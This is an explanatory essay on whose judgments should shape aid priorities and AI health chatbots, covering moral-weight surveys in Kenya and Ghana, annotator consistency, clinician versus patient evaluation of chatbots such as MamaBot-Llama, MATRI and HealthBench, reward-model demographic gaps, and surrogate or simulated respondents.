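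The final number depends on how researchers handle never-switchers. IDinsight's main estimate used only each person's first three choices, which in effect capped how much a refusal could count. Redfern said that including the refusals in full would make the value about 50 times higher. Among people who did switch, about half valued a life at $30,000 or less, a weight of roughly 105. The philosophy blog Vacchablogga considers using the median to limit the influence of absolute views, but points out that this fails if most people hold them. Most people surveyed in Ghana did hold them. The blog also objects that choosing a cap requires some idea of the right answer, which makes it unclear why a survey was needed.

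In 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and gave their answers 60% of the weight in setting its age scale. Another 10% went to a former set of staff weights. The last 30% went to years of life lost, a standard health measure that also stood in for the survey of people in Kenya and Ghana, because that survey's results by age were too uneven. GiveWell kept the overall ratio of about 100 doublings to one death averted. Its current weights are 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. People in Kenya and Ghana therefore influenced how GiveWell compares lives with money, but its donors had more say over whose lives count most. GiveWell admits that those donors knew little about the lives in question and were not very diverse. Founders Pledge, according to its *Our approach to moral weights*, gives the views of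 people in extreme poverty a third of the weight when it compares lives with income.

### Adults answered for the youngest children

The largest gap between staff and respondents concerns children under five, who were not surveyed themselves. Parents and carers said how much they would pay to protect a child, and adults chose which ages their community should save. Some said they would pay less for a child because children's medicine usually costs less, so their answers partly reflected medicine prices.

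Vacchablogga asks why other people's preferences should determine how bad a child's death is for the child, who may never have met them. One possible answer is that adults in the same community know more than GiveWell's staff about what a child there can expect from life. But their preferences still aren't the child's own. They are answering as surrogates, and even if IDinsight recorded their answers accurately, that doesn't show they are good surrogates.

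### When is an answer a preference?

AI developers who collect comparisons face the same problem, usually knowing less about the people answering. Ghafouri and colleagues changed the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts by removing inconsistent annotators. They distinguish real preferences from missing opinions, opinions formed on the spot, and answers caused by a faulty task or a misreading. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two similarly dangerous requests about a nuclear reactor harm scores of 100 and 0.

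They suggest that a real preference should stay stable over time and across different wordings, fit with the person's other views and predict her behaviour. Never-switchers do well on some of these tests and poorly on others. Their share in Kenya stayed about the same, though IDinsight interviewed different people, and many gave reasons that fitted their choices. But direct wording produced more refusals, and nobody watched the respondents divide a real budget.

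Filtering out inconsistent people would tend to keep those with absolute rules and lose some of those who find the choice difficult, because someone who weighs each offer has many more chances to contradict herself than someone who always saves the child. Something similar may have happened in the AI data, where the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, and they leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. If people with little schooling failed IDinsight's comprehension tests more often, the willingness-to-pay results are less representative of the poorest respondents, whose views the survey was meant to add.

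A pairwise comparison mostly hides the reasons for a preference. Suppose a mother always prefers the chatbot answer that sends her to a clinic, however far away it is. The developer sees a strong, consistent preference. The mother may believe that any sacrifice is worth making for her baby, think this is what a nurse would want to hear, or doubt that the home treatment in the other answer works. Preference-based fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction in all three cases, although in the last one better information might change her mind.

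A developer could let people reject both answers, ask a sample of them why, and repeat some questions in different words a few weeks later. She could then train the model with and without the refusals and see whether its advice changes. She needs to settle what the refusals mean only if the advice changes. Somebody would then have to decide how to count them, and the people who refused should have a say.

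In 2026, IDinsight called for similar research on AI. It wants future surveys to include group discussion, so that people can work out their priorities together. Discussion could help those who have never considered the question, but it would also change what the researchers measure. When IDinsight tried group budgeting exercises before the 2019 survey, people tended to divide the money very evenly. They may have come to think an even split was fair, or they may have wanted to avoid arguing with their neighbours.

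## Who judges the answers of health chatbots, and would patients judge them the same way?

IDinsight asked people in Kenya and Ghana what they valued, though their answers were hard to use. Developers of health chatbots more often ask doctors, with good reason, since a patient may not notice a wrong dose. But doctors also judge whether an answer is clear, kind and practical, and on those points they stand in for patients, who may judge differently.

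### Two doctors in Nigeria

HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation with WhatsApp chatbots on pregnancy and vaccination, tested whether training on local material would improve an open model. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1: MamaBot-Llama on over 36,000 question-answer pairs about maternal health, and Vax-Llama on over 9,000 about vaccination. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, not preference-based fine-tuning. Two Nigerian doctors then compared each new model with the original on 100 questions per topic, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 and flagged problems.

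| | Original, maternal | MamaBot-Llama | Original, vaccination | Vax-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Relevance to African settings | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Advice unsuited to the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Tuning improved the answers on maternal health but made those on vaccination worse. About two thirds of Vax-Llama's safety concerns involved the cold chain, the refrigeration that keeps vaccines usable. Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. Clinicians had curated about 32% of the maternal pairs, while GPT-4o had produced 89% of the vaccination pairs from web pages and no clinician had contributed any. The vaccination set was also a quarter the size of the maternal set, so the study can't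 separate the effect of size from the effect of how the pairs were produced.

The doctors also gave overall preferences, choosing MamaBot-Llama in 78% of cases but scoring Vax-Llama and the original almost equally, at 4.16 and 4.14. A developer who trained on those preferences alone would have had almost no warning that safety concerns had risen fivefold.

Both doctors work for HelpMum and are co-authors of the study, but they marked down one of their employer's own models, which is some evidence that they judged fairly. A bigger limitation is that they rated ease of understanding on behalf of mothers. Language models wrote the test questions, and Ajibade and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked patients' perspectives. The doctors did notice some practical problems, and one objected that the original model recommended ultrasound scans more often than a rural clinic could manage.

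### Three experts in India

MATRI, a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India, answers in English, Hindi and Assamese. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *MATRI* how maternal-health experts helped design the criteria for a good answer. The original four were correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural fit. The experts kept raising problems that didn't fit these, so the researchers expanded the list to 13, adding criteria such as flagging emergencies, admitting when it doesn't know and replying in the user's language. An LLM judge, Gemini Pro, then scored answers to 781 questions from real users.

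At first the judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised answers that expressed uncertainty, and it marked India-specific guidelines as wrong. Agreement improved when the researchers gave the judge the guideline passages behind each answer.

The experts also wrote fixed replies for urgent symptoms. In tests, the software recognised the need for care in 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of cases that needed attention the same day. But the fixed replies were at first only in English, so a woman who wrote in Assamese could have received urgent advice she couldn't read. For the same reason, adding this safety step lowered the software's score for replying in the user's language.

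Three experts reviewed 59 of the answers. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for local fit and 0.14 for communication quality. On a three-point scale, the experts' ratings differed on average by only about 0.3 points for correctness and local fit and 0.4 for communication quality. Still, they agreed less about good communication than about correct medicine, which weakens the case for letting them speak for mothers on communication.

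A randomised pilot with about 30,000 users offers indirect evidence of users' views. Over 14 days, people assigned to MATRI sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages, compared with 0.73 for people assigned to an older system. They may have found MATRI more useful, although a confusing answer can also prompt another question. About four in five users in each group sent no substantive messages.

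### Thirty students in Lahore

For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 30 women at a public college in a low-income part of Lahore, Pakistan, before building a chatbot about menstrual health. Thirteen women from this and similar colleges used it for two weeks.

The workshops revealed needs that doctors' rating forms rarely cover. The women typed in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), often mixed with English. They relied on cheap data packages that cover WhatsApp but not web searches. They skimmed long answers, and most avoided speaking to a chatbot about such a private subject. Six of the 13 women in the trial shared a phone with a mother or sister, and some of them deleted or archived the chat. One woman hesitated to ask personal questions until the chatbot used a feminine verb form, which made her think of it as female.

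They also spotted advice that was harmless in general but useless or dangerous where they lived. Snapchat's chatbot had suggested a walk to one woman at night, when going out was unsafe. ChatGPT suggested lying under a tree for period pain, which is little help to someone with no private outdoor space.

The women were less reliable judges of medical facts. One checked a single answer on Google, found the same name for the condition, and concluded that the other answers would be correct too. The researchers had a gynaecologist write the answers that the chatbot drew on, and a doctor helped to monitor the conversations. This kept the medical content sound, but the chatbot still misunderstood a question that relied on local ideas about health. Many Pakistanis describe foods and medicines as "hot" or "cold" according to their supposed effect on the body. When a woman asked whether a dental medicine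 was "warm" and had therefore caused bleeding, the chatbot treated this as a question about temperature.

Asking users in a group also has limits. The women asked the chatbot about pregnancy, menopause and urinary infections, none of which had come up in the workshops. They were also students who could read, and a text service that protects their privacy excludes women who need answers spoken aloud.

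| Judges | What they looked for | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| HelpMum's doctors | Accuracy, safety, local relevance, clarity | Whether a mother understands the advice and can follow it |
| MATRI's experts | Correctness, danger signs, honesty about uncertainty, plain language | Which wording users find clear and kind |
| Students in Lahore | Everyday language, low data cost, brevity, privacy, a female persona | A plausible answer that is medically wrong |

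### HealthBench, a rubric by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench turns physicians' judgments into a test that any developer can run. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets it.

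If a pregnant woman asks about a two-day headache, a physician might give the answer 10 points for telling her to see someone today, 5 for asking about her vision, and −8 for suggesting a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. An answer that tells her to see someone today but also suggests the drug would score 2 out of a possible 15. The weights reflect priorities as well as medical knowledge. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians don't explain why one item counts for more than another. Some developers also train models on HealthBench prompts, so these priorities can affect what a chatbot learns.

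Physicians don't always agree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases it analysed had exactly two graders, so when physicians disagree, there is usually no majority. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a physician in grading answers, but patients might grade them differently.

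*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions on sexual and reproductive health and scored poorly, though local health workers had rated several of the answers highly. Asked about breastfeeding in public, it correctly said that Indian law doesn't forbid it and suggested a shawl for privacy, but the rubric required the answer to cover US law and differences between countries. Asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, it gave Indian prices and said that government hospitals fit coils free, but the rubric required US insurance coverage and dollar prices.

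Some of these criteria make sense for a general chatbot that doesn't know where its user lives. Others may have revealed real weaknesses in the answers. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and couldn't sleep. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. Dey and colleagues object that the rubric required the answer to name antidepressants, which a chatbot perhaps shouldn't recommend. But the woman had also said that she didn't know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor, so telling her to consult one didn't solve her main problem.

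The judges who defended Myna Bolo's answers were two of the researchers, not users. But Dey and colleagues report from their work with the community that users prefer brief next steps and warning signs. HealthBench's model answers are often very long, sometimes several hundred words.

### HealthBench's successors

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which it released with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes it as a benchmark for clinical tasks. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) examined its 1,135 criteria and classed 150 as non-clinical, such as those about formatting or asking for context. It found support in medical guidelines for 881 of the other 985, so the physicians' medical judgments were mostly sound.

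OpenAI also uses both benchmarks to measure the ordinary ChatGPT, which more than 230 million people a week consult about health. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports working with more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 49 languages, who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. It doesn't say how many of the physicians came from each country, including Nigeria. In one comparison, a panel of physicians rated answers written by models and by other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' and found that they failed less often to fit advice to local healthcare. OpenAI describes no role for patients in setting the criteria or judging the answers.

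Other developers have changed where the expertise comes from. *ClinConsensus* has physicians curate 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. *GAPS* generates its criteria automatically from medical guidelines. These changes can fix a rubric that assumes American healthcare or gives no evidence for its rules, but developers still can't learn from them which safe answer a patient could use.

### Whose preferences do reward models match?

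The preferences inside a reward model are harder to inspect than a rubric, so researchers compare the model's choices with those of different groups. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reward models on PRISM, a data set in which more than 1,500 people around the world rated chatbot answers. They counted how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as the person had. For each trait used to group people, they measured the gap in agreement between the groups a model matched best and worst.

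| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models (percentage points) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

A gap of 8 points means the model agrees with the best-matched group on eight more pairs of answers out of 100 than it does with the worst-matched group. The differences by location were statistically significant for eight of the nine models, and those by English proficiency for four. When groups are small, chance can widen the gap between best and worst, so the figures for religion may overstate the real gap.

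Preference data seem to be part of the cause. Two reward models with the same base model but different preference data had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points. Li and colleagues suspect that annotators are concentrated in a few regions, though they didn't test this. They build on a 2024 finding by Ryan and others that preference tuning changed models' performance unequally across locations.

Participants in Africa were among the PRISM groups whose stated preferences for chatbot answers differed most from those of other groups. But PRISM covers general conversation, not medical advice, and Li and colleagues did not examine dialect. A participant's English proficiency is weak evidence of how well a model would serve someone who writes in Nigerian Pidgin.

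In English, MATRI's safety software caught 91% of cases needing care, compared with 89% in Hindi and 86% in Assamese. There were only 90 such cases per language, so the differences could be due to chance. They also reflect the whole safety system, not preference tuning alone.

### When patients and clinicians judge the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and generally rated ChatGPT highest, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

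However, physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The results therefore don't show how laypeople would have rated accuracy. Nine of the ten laypeople lived in Europe, and all were at university or had a degree.

Patients can distinguish more sharply between physicians and chatbots when the stakes are higher. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to people with cancer. The panel trusted both about equally for patient education. For medical decisions, 49.5% of the ratings for physicians' replies were "mostly trustworthy", compared with 11.7% for the chatbot's.

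Different judges tend to agree about empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients, clinicians and third parties usually rated AI answers at least as empathetic as physicians'. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found higher empathy ratings for AI in 13 of 15 studies, but cautions that these studies relied on proxy raters. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that answers rated more empathetic sometimes fitted the scientific consensus less well and had more potential for harm.

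People can also rate a chatbot's answer highly without wanting to rely on a chatbot. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), language models' answers received higher ratings than therapists' answers, but 76% of users preferred to take mental health questions to a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general information.

Comparable ratings from patients and clinicians in poorer countries are hard to find. HelpMum used doctors' ratings, MATRI used an LLM judge and experts, and the Lahore researchers interviewed women about answers based on a gynaecologist's work. Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy*, tested three chatbots on 17 pregnancy questions for Indian women, but used doctors' answers as the standard and formulas to measure how readable the English was. Such formulas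 use features like syllable counts, so they can't show whether a woman would know what to do after reading an answer.

### Which judgments should clinicians make?

Clinicians should overrule patients on doses, drug interactions, vaccine storage and which symptoms are dangerous. A patient who prefers a reassuring answer about heavy bleeding may die if she relies on it. Patients should usually decide on tone, privacy, language and length, because they know what they understand and who else reads their messages.

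Other questions need both the patient's and the clinician's knowledge. A patient knows whether she can afford a medicine, but a clinician has to say whether a cheaper one is safe. The patient also knows that the clinic is closed on Sunday and the nearest hospital is two buses away, while the clinician knows whether she can wait until Monday.

Even advice about danger signs involves costs that clinicians may not see. Let $p$ be the chance that a symptom is an emergency, $h$ the harm of missing one, and $c$ the cost of an unnecessary trip. Sending her for care is better on average when

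$$p>\frac{c}{c+h}$$

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, she should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. If the trip costs her ten times as much, because she loses a day's wages and has to hire a car, the threshold rises to about 9%. For a seizure, the chance is far above both thresholds, so a clinician's rule is enough. For a mild symptom, the decision depends on both the clinician's estimate of that chance, $p$, and the cost of the trip, $c$, which the woman knows. In MATRI's tests, the software sent 24 of 180 non-urgent cases for care. A chatbot could reduce the cost by suggesting a nurse she can phone, so that she doesn't have to accept more risk because she lives far away.

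Developers could build this division into training. Clinicians would first reject every unsafe answer, and patients would then choose between the safe ones, perhaps by listening to them in their own language. The patients' choices would become the comparisons for preference-based fine-tuning. Adding patients' and clinicians' scores together would be riskier, because an answer that recommended a dangerous dose could still score well for its friendly tone.

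The two sets of judgments can still conflict, since a shorter answer may leave out a warning. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite physicians' answers, and patients preferred the rewrites for their clarity and tone. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure, but Barone and colleagues warn that this measure can miss a wrong dose. A clinician would therefore need to check the version patients prefer before a chatbot learns from it.

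## Who may speak for people who are not asked, and how much should each group count?

A doctor who rates a chatbot's answer may be judging the medicine, guessing what a patient would like, or applying the developer's guidelines. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment, those who give evidence, and those who hold authority as representatives of the public. When beneficiaries give no feedback, the annotator's role determines who would be a good stand-in for them and how to check that person's work.

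### Three roles for an annotator

Suppose a planner at ARMMAN has two lists of mothers to phone next week and asks annotators which list is better. If their job is to judge on her behalf, they should answer as she would if she had the time. She should choose people who tend to agree with her, and she can overrule them when they don't. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in this role when they had it compare reward functions only by how well they served the planner's command.

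Annotators who give evidence can tell the planner something she doesn't know, either a fact, such as which women are likely to fall ill, or what the mothers want. Annotators who have authority act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on who they are, whether or not they are right, so the planner has a reason to follow their choice even if she thinks it is a mistake.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers |
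|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the planner's judgment | People who tend to agree with her | "Which list best fits our policy?" | Compare them with her own answers |
| Evidence about facts | Health workers and doctors who know the risks | "Which list will prevent more illness?" | See whether experts agree, and what happens to the women |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of mothers, or people who know their views well | "Which list would most mothers here choose?" | See whether the sample resembles the mothers, and don't treat disagreement as error |
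| Authority | Mothers drawn at random | "As a representative of the mothers, which list should we use?" | See whether the draw was fair and everyone understood the choice |

Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. If ARMMAN invited mothers as representatives and then dropped those who disagreed with its manager, it would remove the independence that gave them authority. It could also tell the public that mothers had made the decision when its own staff had. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Vague instructions cause a milder problem. If annotators are told only to pick the "better" list, one may apply the NGO's policy, another her medical knowledge and another her own sense of fairness, and the average of their choices has no clear meaning.

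Coyne recommends splitting a task into parts and choosing a role for each. Whether a call will keep a woman listening is a question of fact. But Verma and colleagues say the programme aims both to raise engagement and to improve health, and no fact settles how much of one to give up for the other, or whether the poorest women should come before those most likely to respond. Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for questions like these, on which reasonable people keep disagreeing.

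The case for extension is that it keeps responsibility with the designers, who also have a legitimate interest in how their product behaves. That argument is persuasive for a chatbot's tone but weaker for deciding which poor women get help, where Coyne's worry that extension risks elitism and paternalism has more force. Authority is hard to acquire, though. A lone annotator has no authority, but a group can acquire some if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to be bound by it. A group drawn from women who answer the phone wouldn't meet the first condition, because a woman without a phone could never be picked.

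### Experts, the people affected, or accountable institutions

One position is that experts should decide what is good for beneficiaries, because experts can see health risks across thousands of women and an individual mother can't. For example, when ARMMAN's software was sending many calls to women at low risk, a manager noticed and corrected it. Experts can also consider infants, and they usually gain nothing personally from the choice of list.

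But medical knowledge doesn't show how much one woman's gain is worth compared with another's, and GiveWell's survey suggested that people who direct aid can weigh outcomes quite differently from those who might receive it. Experts may also miss facts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue that social position affects what people notice, and that marginalised groups can often see problems others overlook. They cite primatology, where researchers credited males with shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and noticed females' active role. If they are right, even a planner who cares only about results has a reason to ask the mothers.

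A more democratic position is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The mothers, unlike the planner, live with the consequences if the priorities are wrong. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what gets decided, so we can't draw up the list of voters first. For a phone programme, everyone eligible for the service is a reasonable approximation, and a random sample can decide on behalf of the rest to keep the cost down. The harder problem is that mothers with phones could outvote the few without. A programme could reserve extra seats for small groups, but somebody would have to decide which groups get them.

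Others would leave the decision to governments and NGOs, because somebody has to manage the budget, answer in court and stop a programme that fails. A panel of mothers that meets for a weekend can't do this. Voters can remove a government and donors can stop funding an NGO, but beneficiaries often can't do either. A mother has no vote on ARMMAN's management, and she can't object to software she has never heard of. Kenya's High Court did strike down a health charge for inadequate public participation, but only after the government had introduced it.

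These positions conflict less if each covers a different part of the decision. Experts can estimate what a call would do for each woman, a representative group of mothers can decide who should come first, and the NGO or ministry can carry out the decision and answer for it. Some people would object to the mothers' role, arguing that hardship has taught the mothers to ask for too little.

### Adaptive preferences and paternalism

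In a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region, so it's hard to believe they were so much healthier. The economist Amartya Sen, who cited the survey in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), argued that deprived people come to accept their situation and adjust their desires to what seems possible. Philosophers call desires adjusted in this way adaptive preferences.

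The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village lacked reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began asking local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A survey before the programme would have recorded little demand for any of these.

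Nussbaum concludes that governments should guarantee everyone certain central capabilities, such as being able to live a life of normal length and be adequately nourished, whatever people currently say they want. Critics call this paternalism, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. She replies that many traditional customs are themselves paternalistic towards women. She also wants the state to secure options without forcing anyone to use them, so a person with enough food is free to fast. Sen was more cautious about fixing a list of capabilities in advance and preferred to let public discussion decide which ones to include and how to weight them.

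Nussbaum's reply works well for offering help, because ARMMAN can offer a live call to a woman who never asked for one, and she can decline. The reply works less well for rationing calls, because a call to one woman uses time that another could have had, and a list of central capabilities doesn't determine which of two poor women should come first.

Adaptive preferences are also a weaker reason for ignoring people than they seem. If a planner dismisses every unwelcome answer as adaptation, she can never learn that she was wrong. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their demands after they received information and talked to each other, so the natural remedy is to inform people about their options before asking what they want.

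### Relatives and health workers as surrogates

Medicine has long had to make decisions for people who can't speak for themselves, such as patients in a coma. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for the surrogate who decides. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen, and under best interests, whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that following that decision is right. So even when a surrogate predicts a patient's wishes correctly, others can still dispute whether to follow them.

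The two standards can lead to different decisions. For example, a woman expecting her third child might not answer because she thinks she already knows the advice. Substituted judgment suggests leaving her alone, but if her last pregnancy had dangerous complications, the best-interests standard suggests phoning her anyway. Only the best-interests standard makes sense for a newborn, who has never had views about health care.

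Most beneficiaries who give no feedback are in neither position. A woman without a phone is a competent adult who could answer if somebody visited her. Doctors turn to surrogates because they can't ask the patient, but a programme often does so because asking is expensive. That expense may justify using surrogates to choose next week's calls, but it's a poor reason to let them set priorities that will last for years.

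Surrogates also make many mistakes. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, mostly life-threatening ones, and surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

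*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies on dementia, gives a median agreement between surrogates and patients of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. It is unclear whether discussing patients' wishes helps surrogates guess them. Shalowitz and colleagues' review found no improvement, but two of the dementia studies, both from the 1990s, found that surrogates did better after discussion. For health workers, *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. This reflects failures of communication and record-keeping as well as bad guesses.

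Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the surrogate with a rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. This crude rule was right in 78.5% of cases, about as often as surrogates who knew the patient personally and faced the same situations (78.4%).

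A rule for predicting preferences can be accurate about individuals and still misrepresent a group. In one survey, 75% of American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting that everyone would refuse life support would be right 75% of the time, but wrong about everyone in the other quarter. If surrogates were right 68% of the time, both about people who would refuse and about people who wouldn't, they would report that 59% refuse (0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32). Asking more surrogates wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 75%. Preference-based fine-tuning requires data on how views are distributed, so a surrogate's accuracy with individuals isn't enough.

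### Language models that answer for an absent group

Language models could make it easier to predict what an individual patient would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend a plan to train a model on a patient's own data so that it can predict her treatment choices. They cite a similar early prototype, built with somewhat different methods, that predicted correctly up to 70.6% of the time, about as well as human surrogates. They admit that nobody can fully check such predictions, because the patient can no longer say what she would have wanted.

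A programme could check predictions about a mother by visiting her. But a woman who has never owned a phone leaves few messages or posts to train a model on, so a developer would probably give the model a short description instead, such as "a 24-year-old woman in rural Odisha who left school after eighth grade", and ask it to answer as she would.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this method against real survey answers, including responses to 16 questions about values from people in 63 countries. They compared four language models with simple baselines fitted to real data, such as a table of the most common answer among people of the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. On the international questions, every language model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The models reproduced overall averages reasonably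 well, so a developer who checked only those could miss the problem.

The models also exaggerated how much people's identity determines their opinions. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to about 67%. When Chen and colleagues used simulated answers to decide which group to target with a product or message, they chose the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. Stronger models have come out since, but that pattern gives no reason to assume they would do better until someone tests them.

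Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, reached a related conclusion from studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. "Flattening" means losing the variety within a group. This is consistent with exaggerating the differences between groups, since a model that makes all poor rural women sound alike will also make them sound unlike everyone else.

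Some evidence supports simulation. In *Beyond WEIRD*, GPT-4's simulated participants gave answers fairly similar on average to those of real people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But the match across questions tended to be weaker for the two Gulf countries, and people in all three countries have far better internet access than the women ARMMAN finds hardest to reach.

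*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports correcting simulated estimates to within 5% bias with as few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey. The best results came from using most of those responses to correct the simulation instead of training the model. For example, suppose a model predicts that 30% of all women in a group want evening calls, and 35% of a sample of 100 of them. Interviewers ask those 100 women and find that 55% do. Adding the 20-point difference to the estimate for the whole group raises it from 30% to 50%. This works only if the sample resembles the group. If all 100 women own phones, the corrected estimate may not be accurate for women who don't.

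Some research on fairness already uses simulated people. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün used DPO to train a model on the preferences of 5,000 simulated Americans and found that the more educated ones gained slightly more. This is weak evidence about real people, because Llama 3 generated answers, was the model being trained, and graded the results. Berber and Oğuztüzün call for checks against human data.

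| Surrogate | What they may know | Evidence of accuracy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Her health, habits and home | Right about 68% of the time on treatment choices | Their interests may differ from hers, as when a husband wants the calls to stop |
| Health workers | Medical risks, and what mothers tell them | Doctors did worse than relatives in several studies | They hear most from women they can reach |
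| Community representatives | Local costs and customs | The studies above didn't test them | They may favour their own supporters, as some local politicians did in Kenya |
| Language models | Patterns in text and past surveys | 11 to 22 points below a simple baseline on values | They can make a stereotype look like data |

None of these surrogates is accurate enough to replace asking mothers directly. Health workers and community representatives seem most useful for finding facts a programme has missed, such as the cost of travelling to the clinic. A language model could help draft questions or extend a small survey of real women.

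### What happens when one group is silent

Even with perfect information about each group, we would still have to decide how much each one should count. Suppose a programme serves equal numbers of women who own a phone, share one or have none. Policy A spends the whole budget on phone calls, while Policy B spends part of it on home visits. The numbers are points of benefit, and we assume that a point represents the same amount of benefit for everyone.

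| | Own a phone | Share a phone | No phone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B has the higher average and does more for the worst-off women. If the programme hears only from women with access to a phone, A's average becomes 7 and B's stays at 5, so A wins. Favouring the worst off would not prevent this, because among the women who answer, the worst off get 6 under A and 5 under B.

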